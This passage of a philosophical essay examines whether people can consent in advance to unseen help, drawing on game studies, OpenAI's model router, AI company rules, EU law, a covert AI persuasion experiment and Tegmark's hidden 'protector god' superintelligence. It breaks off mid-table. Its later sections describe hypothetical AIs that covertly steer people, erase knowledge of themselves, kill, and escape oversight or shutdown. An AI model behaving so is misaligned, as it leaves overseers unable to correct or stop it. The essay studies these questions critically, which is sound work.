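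Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, studied one-on-one shooting matches between people with and without disabilities. Four players had disabilities of the arms or hands and five did not. They played under four conditions, with or without aiming help and with or without disclosure.

The help narrowed the average gap in score from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Disabled players won three to five matches with help and none or one without it. Both groups found the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable, and disclosure made no notable difference to the scores or the ratings.

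In interviews, seven of the nine players said the help should be disclosed. None of the disabled players felt a need to hide it. Inexperienced players without disabilities wanted to know because it would make losing easier to accept, while the skilled ones expected to win anyway and didn't mind whether they were told. Sako and colleagues also showed recordings to 29 spectators, 17 of whom had disabilities. The spectators too rated the assisted matches as fairer and more enjoyable.

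The inexperienced opponents present a problem that mostly doesn't arise in Nadia's exam week. Nadia can agree to hidden aiming help for herself, but she can't agree for Lena, who will lose matches because of it and may conclude that she is getting worse. Hidden help in a competition therefore needs the opponent's agreement too.

Nine players are too few to show that disclosure is harmless. The concern about pride applies mainly to the four disabled players, and even if all four had felt less proud after disclosure, chance alone would produce four changes in the same direction one time in eight. The comparison may also be weaker than it looks, because the same people played in every condition. Players who had already been through a disclosed match knew in later matches without disclosure that the game could help them, but not whether it was doing so. They were much like someone who had been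 given a general warning, which might explain why disclosure changed so little.

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, tested a general warning directly. They had 120 people play a game, for what appeared to be 90 seconds, in which they shot zombie toys. For half of them, the countdown secretly slowed when they were doing badly and sped up when they were doing well. Independently of this, they divided the players into three groups of 40 and gave each group a different amount of information.

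| What players heard beforehand | Average score | Immersion, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 336 | – |
| The timer responds to your performance | 408 | No significant difference (p = 0.093) |
| How the timer responds to your performance | 384 | Significantly higher (p = 0.015) |

The middle row is closest to Nadia's January agreement, because those players knew that the game would adjust but not how. They scored significantly higher than players who had been told nothing, and they showed no sign of being less immersed. A full explanation did no harm either, although some players used it to try to extend their time.

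Half of the players who heard about the adaptive timer actually had an ordinary one, and hearing about it raised their immersion about as much as it did for the others. So believing they had help did players some good even when they weren't getting any help, as perceived support seems to. The effect persisted in a second experiment, in which 60 people played a different game for longer.

These results show that a general warning can leave enjoyment intact, but they don't show how it affects pride, because Denisova and Cairns measured how absorbed players were and not how much credit they took for their scores. The players had also heard a neutral explanation, that the timer responded to their performance. Hearing that the clock would slow because they were bad at the game might have had a different effect.

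### Which benefits survive a general warning

A stimulator's current acts on Erik's brain whatever he believes about it, so he loses very little by being warned. Much of Paul's help works the same way. If he moves the plumber's visit, Nadia gets a free Tuesday whether or not she suspects him.

Other benefits, such as an evening free of worry about the exam, depend on Nadia not thinking about the help at the time. She can still get these benefits after a general warning, as long as it doesn't make her look for Paul's help everywhere. In Martin and Katz's small experiment, the placebo effect persisted despite a general warning.

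Pride in having done something alone is the hardest benefit to protect. Suppose the game helps Nadia in a random half of her matches against Lena, and that she wins 40% of those matches but only 10% of the rest. In 100 matches she wins 20 with help and five without. If she has been warned only that the game sometimes helps, she has to regard each of those 25 wins, including the five she earned alone, as 80% likely to have been assisted.

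If the game told her after each match whether it had helped, she could take full credit for those five wins. She would have less reason to be proud of the other 20, although she would have won about five of them anyway. Telling her each time protects more of her pride than a general warning does, and the game can do it after the match, when it won't distract her.

How much pride she stands to lose also depends on what the help does. Bullet magnetism does part of the aiming, which is the skill the game is supposed to test. Paul gives Nadia a quiet week, but she still has to study and sit the exam herself, so she can know about his help and take most of the credit for her mark. The disabled players in Sako's experiment may have felt something similar, since the help made up for a difficulty with their hands and left the tactics to them.

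Paul could use the game's method. He could stop helping Nadia during some of her exam weeks, without telling her in advance which ones, and show her the list once the results were in. She would then know which marks she had earned without help, and could see whether they were much lower than the others.

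## AI assistants that steer users without saying so

Paying ChatGPT users can choose which AI model answers them. In September 2025, some who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they liked, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes replied instead when a conversation turned emotional. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had set up these switches for users' benefit and did not announce each one.

### A different model for sensitive messages

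OpenAI had published its plan beforehand, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

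Suppose Nadia has selected GPT-4o and is revising for an exam with it. She types that she can't cope and is going to fail. A router, software that picks a model for each message, sends this message to a more careful model, which suggests that she talk to someone. Then she asks for ten practice questions, and GPT-4o answers again.

After complaints from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the router in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that it worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the subject matter as "sensitive and emotional topics", which the technology site The Decoder pointed out was broader than acute distress. Most readers of the first notice would have expected something narrower, although OpenAI could answer that acute distress was only an example.

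Some users could tell without asking that their chat had switched models. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025), quotes a help page about a "Used GPT-5" label, and *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* complains of such labels in a chat set to GPT-4o. So a watchful user could identify at least some of the switches, which is roughly what Bovens asks of hidden influence. But a person in distress is unlikely to check which model is comforting them.

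Users could not refuse the switch. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and wanted adults to choose for themselves. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user paying for GPT-4o could not lock a chat to it and asked for a way to opt out. Another forum user thought OpenAI was trying to save computing resources. That may be wrong, but users could not learn OpenAI's reason from a label, which can only show which model answered.

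OpenAI had a good reason not to offer everyone an opt-out, since some of the people who most needed the protection might have turned it off. The message-by-message design also has some merit. Xu, Ji and colleagues argue in *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) that protection should respond to what is happening in a conversation and end when that changes, instead of permanently labeling someone as vulnerable. They also warn that a colder reply can hurt a person in distress. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o for months might well have felt rejected when the tone changed.

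In October 2025 OpenAI updated its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending the sensitive messages to it, according to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT would still name the active model when asked. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which ended the argument over that model without giving users the control they had asked for. But users were still campaigning for its return eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

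Users continued to complain about hidden model switches in 2026, though the evidence for them is thin. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user infers a swap from differences in benchmark results. Usage records can at least lead users to ask whether a switch happened. In *GPT-5.6 Luna appears in my usage statistics*, a user reports finding a model they had never selected.

A newer measure resembles Paul's help more closely. OpenAI announced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). When someone shows signs of suicidal thoughts or of wanting to hurt others, a model writes a short note that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation where the danger would otherwise be hard to see. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. With the default model at the time, the notes improved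 the rate of safe responses in test conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

These are good results for help that people don't notice. But the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether people can read the notes about them. Nadia could find out which model had answered her on Thursday, but if a note wrongly recorded that she had talked about hurting herself, she might never learn why ChatGPT had become so cautious.

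### What accepting the terms authorizes

Everyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts terms of service, and such terms usually let a company change its product. OpenAI could therefore say that users authorized the router in advance. The arrangements for research, health data and money suggest conditions that this authorization should meet.

| Condition | Terms of service alone | The router in autumn 2025 |
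|---|---|---|
| The person knows the policy | Seldom, since many people don't read them | Only if they had read the announcement |
| The policy has limits | Few | Sensitive topics, without a clear boundary |
| The person can check single acts | Usually not | Yes, by asking or from a label |
| The person can refuse and keep the rest | No | No |
| Someone independent reviews it | Not normally | Outside experts advised OpenAI, which made the decisions |

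Accepting the terms alone does badly on every row. Ploug and Holm's Danish survey found that many people skip them. Even someone who reads them carefully learns only that the product may change, so accepting them is close to blanket consent.

The terms may still bind users legally. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) discusses contracts of adhesion, whose terms customers must accept unchanged to get the service. Courts seldom interfere with these contracts, even when the terms are bad. Manson would add that nobody has to use ChatGPT. That point is fair to a new customer, but less fair to one who subscribed to use a particular model and then found that the choice had exceptions.

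The announcement gave users much better notice than the terms did, but only if they read it. OpenAI could have got much closer to real advance authorization by asking each user, "If you seem to be in distress, may we switch to a more careful model without telling you at the time?" Nadia could answer that on a calm day in January. OpenAI might still override a "no" when someone's life seemed to be in danger, but it could tell her so when it asked.

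### Whether more information would help

Berzuk and colleagues, writing about social robots, doubt that better explanations would make consent meaningful. These robots smile, follow people with their eyes and hesitate as if unsure. People respond to these signals instinctively, whatever they know about the machine. So even a fully informed person may trust a robot as though it cared about them, and make decisions they would not otherwise have made.

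In one experiment, people did a series of menial tasks for a robot. They knew they could quit at any time, but when they tried to, the robot prodded them to carry on, and almost half obeyed. Some obeyed even though they thought the robot was broken or mistaken. People helped another robot for nearly 30% longer when it followed a script that matched their cultural background.

Berzuk and colleagues think physical robots provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so their argument still applies to ChatGPT, but less strongly. They mention Replika, a chatbot companion whose maker switched off its erotic conversations in 2023. Users had known all along that Replika was software, yet they were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention.

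Information gives people some protection against persuasion by AI. In an American survey experiment with 2,144 people, the strongest of several warnings about bias in language models reduced the persuasive effect of a short ChatGPT conversation by 28%, which left most of the effect in place. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection from a small amount of teaching.

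People can validly agree to things they won't be able to resist. Someone who buys a ticket for a sad film knows that the characters don't exist and expects to cry anyway. She decides before the film starts, with a fair idea of how it will affect her. Berzuk and colleagues make a compatible suggestion for robots. They suggest confining any false impression to matters that have little bearing on whether the person would consent. Miller and Wendler put a similar limit on deception in research.

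This answer defends the original agreement better than it defends the right to stop. The people doing menial tasks had that right and gave it up under very mild pressure. Users should therefore be able to turn off unseen help in a settings menu, without having to tell the assistant and listen to its reply.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published its rules for its Claude models in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude is supposed to influence people by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. As a check, Askell and colleagues suggest that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, or create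 false impressions through selective framing. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The current edition, dated 29 October 2026, is organized around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Two of them bear on hidden influence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had earlier summarized one of the Spec's aims as "avoiding steering users with an agenda". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and found them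 similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI admits that current models do not fully meet the new Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Whether such rules allow unnoticed help is becoming a practical question, because assistants now work while their users are doing something else. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects it to other apps and decides what it may do on its own. Suppose Nadia has a similar agent that runs on Claude and can manage her email and calendar. In January she tells it, "In exam weeks, hold back anything that can wait, and don't tell me about it." In June it holds back 14 emails and moves a dentist's appointment.

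This passes the test of comfortable disclosure, which requires that Claude could comfortably reveal its influence, not that it report each email. Nadia knows the policy, and if she asks on Wednesday whether Claude is holding anything back, it can tell her. Since she agreed to the policy, there is also no reason to worry that Claude is pursuing an agenda other than hers.

Paul's claim that Nadia's mother must be busy would fail the test. Claude could decline to go into detail, but it shouldn't tell Nadia that her inbox is quiet because nobody has written. It seems she couldn't authorize that lie in January either. The constitution does not treat role-play that a user has set up as lying, but that user knows the answers are fiction, whereas Nadia would have to believe the lie for it to calm her. So Anthropic's rules seem to let users give general consent to Claude withholding information, but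 not to Claude misleading them.

The test's weakness is that the helper applies it. Paul would be comfortable telling Nadia that he had kept Lena away, because he thinks it was good for her. A well-meaning helper can feel comfortable disclosing almost anything. It would be safer for the helper to consider whether Nadia would object if she found out, and to ask her when in doubt. The new Model Spec includes guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. This should improve their guesses, although even a good guess doesn't count as consent.

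OpenAI's router shows another limit. The company disclosed the influence by announcing the policy, and ChatGPT named the model when asked, but many users still objected because they wanted a choice.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act deals with hidden influence directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans the sale or use of an AI system if four things are true:

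1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These aim to distort someone's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

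A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The fourth condition leaves a lot of hidden influence outside the ban. Nadia's agent falls outside it because a late newsletter does nobody significant harm. An AI version of Bovens's subliminal carrots probably does too. Article 5 protects people from significant harm, but it does not give them a general right to notice when someone is influencing them.

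The Act does protect third parties, which consent between two people cannot do. If an assistant manipulated Nadia into a decision that seriously harmed Lena, the harm to Lena would count, even if the company had not intended any harm. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, also mentions harm that builds up over time, though three months of missed Thursdays would hardly be significant enough.

Article 5 contains no general exception for people who agreed beforehand, so a clause in the terms of service would not make harmful manipulation lawful. Under Recital 29, however, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness or physical rehabilitation, if it follows the applicable law and medical standards. One such standard is the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative.

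For a patient with a brain stimulator, like Erik, consent applies alongside a doctor's duties and a regulator's approval. The recital does not specify whether the patient must consent to each act or could agree to a policy. A doctor who followed Alfano's proposal and got permission not to name some side effects would have to look to medical law for the answer.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

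In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot could persuade people who didn't know it was trying to. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

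| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Covert argument had very little effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because participants have to sit through an argument that ordinary chatbot users can avoid. This fits with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which finds no real-world sign of the strong effects that researchers keep measuring.

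The experiment doesn't show that secrecy itself made the arguments weaker. The covert chatbot could argue only once the policy came up, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy, so the two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to give both groups the same arguments and tell only one group that the chatbot was taking a side.

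The results are also weak evidence about assistants that help their users. The chatbot was working against what its users believed, and they had good reason to resist. Nadia wants to pass her exam, and her agent is trying to help her. An assistant that controls what reaches its user can also have a large effect without being persuasive. If Nadia's agent holds back an email on Tuesday, she won't read it that day, however stubborn she is.

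But when help works by changing someone's mind, the experiment is a reason to be open about it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot falls between the two, because its users could inspect its arguments but not its purpose. If Nadia's agent thinks she should drop one of her two autumn exams, it should probably tell her so in one frank conversation rather than spend eight weeks hinting.

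## A superintelligent AI that helps people unseen

OpenAI's router acted on some messages, and Nadia's agent acts on her inbox and calendar, but in *Life 3.0* the physicist Tegmark (2017) imagines an AI that quietly looks after everything. It appears in one of twelve scenarios he describes for how the race to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might end. In this "protector god" scenario, an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI raises human happiness, but only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own lives. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

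The AI's interventions look like luck. Tegmark suggests it might avert an accidental nuclear war or give people ideas for useful inventions in their sleep. He also imagines it in the 1930s, realizing what Hitler was planning and giving him a fatal stroke.

In another scenario, the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that a similar AI rules, and most people approve (Conn, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, 2017). People live in luxury, and each wears a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or kill them. Tegmark compares the two scenarios using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which has food and safety at the bottom. The dictator meets these basic needs flawlessly. The protector god also tries to let people feel that their lives have meaning and purpose, so it mostly leaves them to make their own decisions. Tegmark expects many people to like the protector god because it resembles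 the God they already believe in or hope for.

Tegmark also lists drawbacks. Some religious people would object to a machine that tries to outdo God. The AI would have to let some preventable suffering happen, because people would notice if it prevented all of it. Tegmark compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who learned of German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only some of the warnings, to keep their success secret. People would also have much less advanced technology than the AI could give them, since it could only hint at inventions they can understand. It might hold back human science to avoid detection.

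So some people would die of diseases the AI could cure, because the cure would look too much like a miracle. Nadia may get more out of Paul's help when he hides it, but the protector god helps people less in order to stay hidden. Tegmark justifies this by saying that people are happier overall if they feel free.

### A hidden AI and a known one

In Tegmark's story, people know about the AI at first. A team called the Omegas builds it and gives it control, and the AI later hides itself and erases people's knowledge of it. Suppose the Omegas first hold a worldwide referendum on this plan, and everyone votes yes. Nadia votes on Monday and by Friday has forgotten both the vote and the AI.

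Nadia did agree, and she may have known more about what she was agreeing to than most people who accept terms of service. But by Friday she can't reconsider her agreement, check whether the AI is keeping to it, or end it. A patient under general anesthetic can't do these things either, and her surgeon still has her consent. But the patient will wake up, and until then other people at the hospital know what she signed. After the Omegas' referendum, only the AI that the terms were meant to bind would know what they were.

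Now suppose that the AI leaves everyone's memory alone. People know that it exists, what it is for and what it may not do, but it doesn't tell them about individual acts. When Nadia misses a train, she doesn't know whether the AI arranged it, but she can still read the agreement, complain about it and vote to change it. This AI could therefore have people's continuing authorization, which the hidden AI lacks even if people once authorized it.

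In *Why states have no right to privacy*, the political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) explains a similar distinction between shallow and deep government secrets. A secret is shallow if citizens know that it exists but not what it contains. For instance, they may know that intelligence services gather information on terrorism suspects, but not how. The secret would be deep if they did not know that anyone was gathering it. Tegmark's AI is a deep secret, and telling people that it exists turns it into a shallow one.

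This would probably reduce the benefit somewhat. People who know they have a guardian may credit it with every piece of luck, or take foolish risks because they expect it to protect them. The experiments with adaptive games suggest that people can enjoy themselves while knowing in general that they are getting help, but a game lasts minutes, while the AI's help would continue for decades. On the other hand, an AI that people knew about could cure diseases openly and hide only the help that works better unnoticed.

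### The case that general consent is enough

People govern their lives by choosing policies as well as single acts. Someone who tells her bank to move a tenth of her pay into savings every month may control her spending better than someone who decides each payday how much to save. If Nadia wants an AI to look after her without telling her, refusing to recognize her general consent takes some control away from her, because it overrules a decision she has made about her own life.

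In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that a lie needs a justification that would stand up in public, including to people who imagine themselves among the deceived. This is a strict test, but she accepts deceptive practices that citizens have openly debated and agreed to beforehand. Unmarked police cars are an example. Voters could ban them, and drivers know the police use them but can't tell which cars they are.

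Immanuel Kant's test of publicity gives a similar result. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant condemns a maxim, the principle behind an act, if its author can't reveal it without defeating its purpose or provoking everyone's opposition. The encyclopedia points out that the test applies only to the maxim, so it may allow secrecy about the act. "We catch speeding drivers with unmarked cars" passes the test because police can announce it while keeping the cars' number plates secret. "I help people in ways they may not notice" passes too. But the hidden AI also follows the principle that nobody should be sure it exists, which it can't announce without revealing its existence.

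In 1999, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that people can't evaluate some policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). Paul has this problem when he wonders whether to ask Nadia about the phone call. Thompson's solution, as Mokrosinska explains it, is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials disclose what kind of secret they keep, their general reasons, and how they decide what to keep secret. Citizens can then accept or reject the secrecy without learning the secrets. For an AI they know about, citizens would vote on which kinds of help it may keep secret, for what reasons, and who checks.

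Mokrosinska thinks authorization requires even less. In her view, a democratic decision binds people because of how officials reached it, not because of its content. Citizens therefore authorize secret policies when they authorize the procedures and limits for making them, even if they don't know what the policies are. She gives the example of someone who looks forward to their own surprise party and asks a friend to keep the plans secret. The friend may then hide the letter about the party, and the guest of honor has a duty not to read it.

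There is a strong case that people could sometimes authorize an AI to help them unseen, since a person can give up the right to know the plans for her birthday, and a nation can give up the right to know where the police cars are. But in both examples people authorize something small, and they find out when the birthday arrives or the police stop them.

### A permission with no edges

Suppose Nadia's country votes on a known AI whose task is to "raise people's happiness without their noticing". She votes yes, Lena votes no, and the proposal passes with 60% of the vote.

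One problem is that permission to raise someone's happiness comes very close to blanket consent. Um recommended naming the domain in which researchers may deceive people, but happiness depends on work, health, love, politics and nearly everything else.

Supporters could answer that the ballot can list prohibited acts, as Marta's investment mandate does. It might forbid the AI to sway elections, choose anyone's partner or kill. Such a list works if it is reasonably clear what each act affects. For Paul, a workable rule was that an act counts as affecting Nadia's friendships if he does it partly to affect them, or if he can foresee that the effect will last. Paul foresees very little, so the rule leaves him free to cook dinner and reschedule the plumber.

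The same rule would leave an AI that foresees almost everything unable to act. Suppose it delays Nadia's train by four minutes so that she won't slip on an icy platform, knowing that she will then sit beside the man she eventually marries. By Paul's rule, it has chosen her partner. If the rule covered only what the AI aims at, the AI could delay the train, but it could also cause almost anything as a side effect of pursuing a harmless aim. No wording of the rule seems to avoid both problems.

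The scope objection is much weaker when the task is smaller. "Prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons" has a fairly clear boundary, and people could agree to it without agreeing to an AI that manages their happiness. An AI that prevents accidental launches might need to keep its methods secret, as a security service does.

### Agreeing to what nobody can picture

Even if the boundary is clear, voters don't know what the AI will do inside it. Nearly everyone would agree to an AI that prevents wars, but many of them would be shocked to learn that it had killed a politician for his intentions. Tegmark's example of Hitler's stroke amounts to such a killing. According to Mokrosinska, Thompson himself admits that people judging a general policy often miss what is controversial about applying it.

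People make other huge decisions, such as marrying or having a child, without knowing what the results will be like, and we don't usually call their consent invalid. Defenders of broad consent for biobanks similarly argue that donors can consent to future studies without knowing what those studies will be.

The comparison with marriage helps only up to a point. Someone about to marry can learn from millions of people who have married, and once married she finds out what she has agreed to and can respond. People who agree to be helped by the known AI have no earlier cases to learn from, and they don't find out afterward what they have agreed to.

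A trial could solve some of these problems. One town could live with the AI for five years and then receive a full account of what it did, which the rest of the country could read before voting. Voters would at least learn whether it had killed anyone. But if engineers kept improving the AI, the town's experience would become a poor guide to its later behavior, and the country would need new trials and votes.

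### Approval that the AI helped to produce

Suppose that ten years later support for the AI has risen from 60% to 95%. Perhaps life has improved and people have noticed. But the AI also influences what they read, whom they meet and how they feel, so it may have made them fonder of the arrangement, possibly without aiming to. We can't tell from the vote alone which explanation is right.

Nadia's renewed agreement with Paul raised the same doubt, but she could also talk to her mother, Lena and her colleagues. Paul had little influence over them, whereas the AI influences everyone she might ask.

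The philosopher David Enoch discusses this kind of doubt in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), which starts from the observation that consent is extremely important yet often suspicious. He discusses adaptive preferences, which are wishes people have adjusted to their circumstances. For example, a person with few options may stop wanting any others.

Yet all approval has causes. A good teacher changes what her students care about, and nobody dismisses their gratitude because she produced it. How she changed them matters more, and so does whether they would still approve if they knew how she did it. The AI could therefore show a thousand randomly chosen people everything it had done to them and ask whether they approved.

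This would be a good test of Paul, but it is a poor test of an AI that writes the account itself and can predict which version each reader will forgive. The ballot could forbid the AI to influence what people think of it, which may be the most valuable limit on the list. But contented people tend to approve of whatever arrangement they live under, so the AI could hardly do its job without raising its own approval.

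*Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Mokrosinska, Blog of the APA, 2026) uses David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication, which bears on what later approval could establish. Reasons that people can give before an act may justify it. An act that nobody could justify beforehand may still be vindicated, meaning that people have no reason, all things considered, to regret it, but this does not make it justified in retrospect. If Nadia's consent in the first year was too vague to cover what the AI did, her honest gratitude in the tenth year doesn't supply the missing consent.

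### People who refused, and people not yet born

Lena voted no. The AI could avoid helping her directly, but it can't prevent its help to others from affecting her. If it gives Nadia an idea that gets Nadia a job Lena also applied for, Lena misses out on the job. If it averts a nuclear war, it protects Lena along with everyone else.

Democracies already apply laws to people who voted against them and to children who had no vote. Lena took part in a fair election and can campaign for repeal. If her side had won, Nadia would have gone without help she wanted. This seems to me a good answer when the AI protects everyone from a common danger, because deciding not to act would also affect everyone.

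It is less convincing when the AI steers individuals. Lena can obey a law, challenge it in court or break it in protest, but an AI that makes her miss a bus gives her no rule to obey or challenge. Mokrosinska faces a related difficulty in defending state secrecy, because the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that nothing can have authority over people it can't communicate with. She answers that some secret policies, such as foreign spying, direct only officials, who know about them. That defense does not cover secret policies that act on citizens themselves.

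The original vote matters less with each new generation. If the voting age was 18, every surviving voter will be at least 78 after 60 years. Each new generation could vote on reaching adulthood, much as Ploug and Holm proposed for health data. But an 18-year-old who has had the AI's help since birth has little idea what life would be like without it. If there were a place where the AI didn't operate, living there for a year or two might help her find out.

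### The kindly master

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should normally let people run their own lives, but he would not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We respect the man's choices because we respect his freedom, and with this choice he gives up all future use of it. Mill writes that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". A country that permanently handed its affairs to an AI would be making a similar contract.

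Mill's argument is against commitments that people can't get out of. It doesn't rule out an agreement they can cancel, though it is far from obvious how they would cancel one with an all-powerful AI.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a broader objection. In *Republicanism* (1997), he imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the slave is unfree even though he does as he likes, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. An AI might treat Nadia perfectly for 50 years and still dominate her, if only its own benevolence stopped it from treating her badly.

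Pettit's theory also suggests how supporters could reply, since he doesn't think all interference is domination. In one of his examples, a person gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and asks them to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over that evening, they are following the owner's instructions. An AI that kept strictly to terms people had set, and could change, would be like this friend.

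But the owner of the cupboard doesn't depend on the friend's goodwill, because a locksmith could open the cupboard. An all-powerful AI would stop when told to only if it were disposed to. A court can dismiss a trustee who breaks the duties of loyalty and record-keeping, but no court could remove this AI by force. Its designers might manage to make it always obey, but Pettit's question would then apply to whoever gives the orders, and everyone else would need a way to verify that the design worked.

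For state secrets, Mokrosinska recommends small committees that can read classified material and include members of the opposition. She acknowledges that these committees usually depend on the secret-keepers to hand over the material. A committee overseeing a superintelligence would also have trouble understanding what it read.

The limits would be weaker still if the ballot let the AI break them to prevent a catastrophe. If the AI also decided what counts as a catastrophe, it could choose when the limits applied. Mokrosinska argues that exceptions for emergencies tend to grow, because every unforeseen threat is a reason to lower the threshold. British ministers used a veto meant for exceptional cases to block the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that the most important minutes would always seem to count as exceptional.

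### Having the last word about the salt

Whether unseen help respects people's autonomy depends partly on what autonomy is. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) separates two concerns. *Sovereignty* means having the final say over matters that are yours to decide. *Nonalienation* means living by the deep commitments you identify with.

Enoch illustrates sovereignty with an example in which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk and wants it anyway. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy because he is the person who should decide, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments.

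Two unconscious patients need a blood transfusion. One would refuse it because of a fear of needles that he regards as a nuisance, and the other because she is a devout Christian Scientist. Nonalienation explains why doctors who go ahead intrude much less on the first patient, because his fear isn't part of how he sees himself, while her faith is central to who she is.

Enoch uses the distinction to explain when it matters that someone *would* have consented. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, because treating people as they would wish, based on their deep commitments, lets them live by those commitments. It can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has decided to have some, it makes no difference what he would have decided under other conditions. He argues that, likewise, a government whose policies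 fit everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship if people have no say.

Unseen help could do very well on nonalienation. Paul misjudged what Nadia needed, so he postponed the study group she relies on. An AI that understood her much better would not have postponed it. It could find opportunities for her to live by what she cares about most, and do so without ever asking her.

Respecting Nadia's sovereignty requires a real decision from her, and advance authorization supplies one. She voted for the policy, but she doesn't have the last word on each act. Enoch can insist on the salt because he sees his daughter holding it. If she had secretly filled the shaker with a low-sodium substitute, he would not have known to object. Had he told her in January, "Look after my diet and don't tell me how," the swap would be much easier to defend. But if he then asked for real salt at dinner, she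 would have to give him some, because his January instruction can't override what he says now about his own food.

The known AI would have to follow the same rule. When someone makes a clear decision about their own life, the AI must not quietly work around it, even if it is sure that the decision conflicts with their deeper aims. Enoch discusses a composer who has apparently made a mistake in her score. Correcting it may respect her sovereignty as well as her commitments, but not if she is insisting that it isn't a mistake.

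Some people are also deeply committed to running their own lives. Unseen help would fail them on both counts, even if it suited their other commitments well. Lena may have voted no for this reason.

### Better rules instead of a guardian

Tegmark's AI preserves a *feeling* of control, but the feeling could be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks people may reasonably want more. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he says he wants to steer his own life, not merely believe that he does. He warns that help from something much stronger than its recipient may cut the link between a person's choices and how things turn out, and that people who believe the help is reliable may stop making an effort.

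Secrecy might reduce the second danger, but it doesn't reduce the first. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts you will earn $999,750 and wants you to have at least $1 million, so it gives you $250. You appear to have earned nearly all the money yourself. Whether your work made any difference depends on what the AI would have done if you hadn't worked.

| What the AI does | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
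|---|---|---|---|
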